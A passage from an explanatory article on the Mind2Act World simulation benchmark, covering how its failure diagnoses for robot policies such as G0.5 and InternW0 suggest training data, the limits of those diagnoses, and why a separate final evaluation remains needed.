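|---|---|
| G0.5 stops before lifting the whiteboard in 299 of 300 episodes | Short ones that start from the states where episodes stop, and from slightly altered versions of those states |
| G0.5 never grasps a piece in 202 of 300 bridge-building episodes | More grasps, with more variation in the object's position and in the contact and timing |
| InternW0 turns on the heat too early in 271 of 300 cooking episodes | Runs in which a step fails and the robot repairs it before continuing |
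| G0.5 and InternW0 fail 924 and 1,011 times because of something they misremember | Varied scenes, with longer gaps between seeing the information and using it |

For the whiteboard task, another set of complete demonstrations would mostly show erasing and drawing, which the policy almost never gets to attempt. Starting demonstrations at the stand adds data where the policy fails. Ankile and colleagues returned to failed placements for the same reason, but Huang and colleagues have not yet retrained a policy on the recommended data and tested it again.

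The advice also depends on an accurate diagnosis. The rules diagnosed between 22% and 38% of failures, depending on the system, and the language model diagnosed most of the rest. Such models often misidentify what went wrong in a robot video. The count of lifted boards comes from the simulator and is more reliable than a judgement that the robot "forgot" something. Because the diagnosis stops at the first serious error, it can't show what would go wrong next if the developer fixed that error.

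#### Whether the distinction disappears

Mind2Act World removes one of the main differences between development testing and final benchmarks, because it reports where a policy fails in enough detail to guide the next round of training. A developer could run it on every checkpoint, just as they would a private test suite.

The benchmark still differs from development tests in other ways. Its designers chose the tasks, which cover one type of robot in simulation. Huang and colleagues have not yet measured how the results relate to those on a physical robot. A developer whose robot arm has to find a green felt ball under a desk lamp still needs to test that arm with that ball and lamp.

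A developer who uses the whiteboard episodes to decide what to record would need separate episodes for an independent final score, preferably with boards, stands and positions outside the range of the earlier ones.
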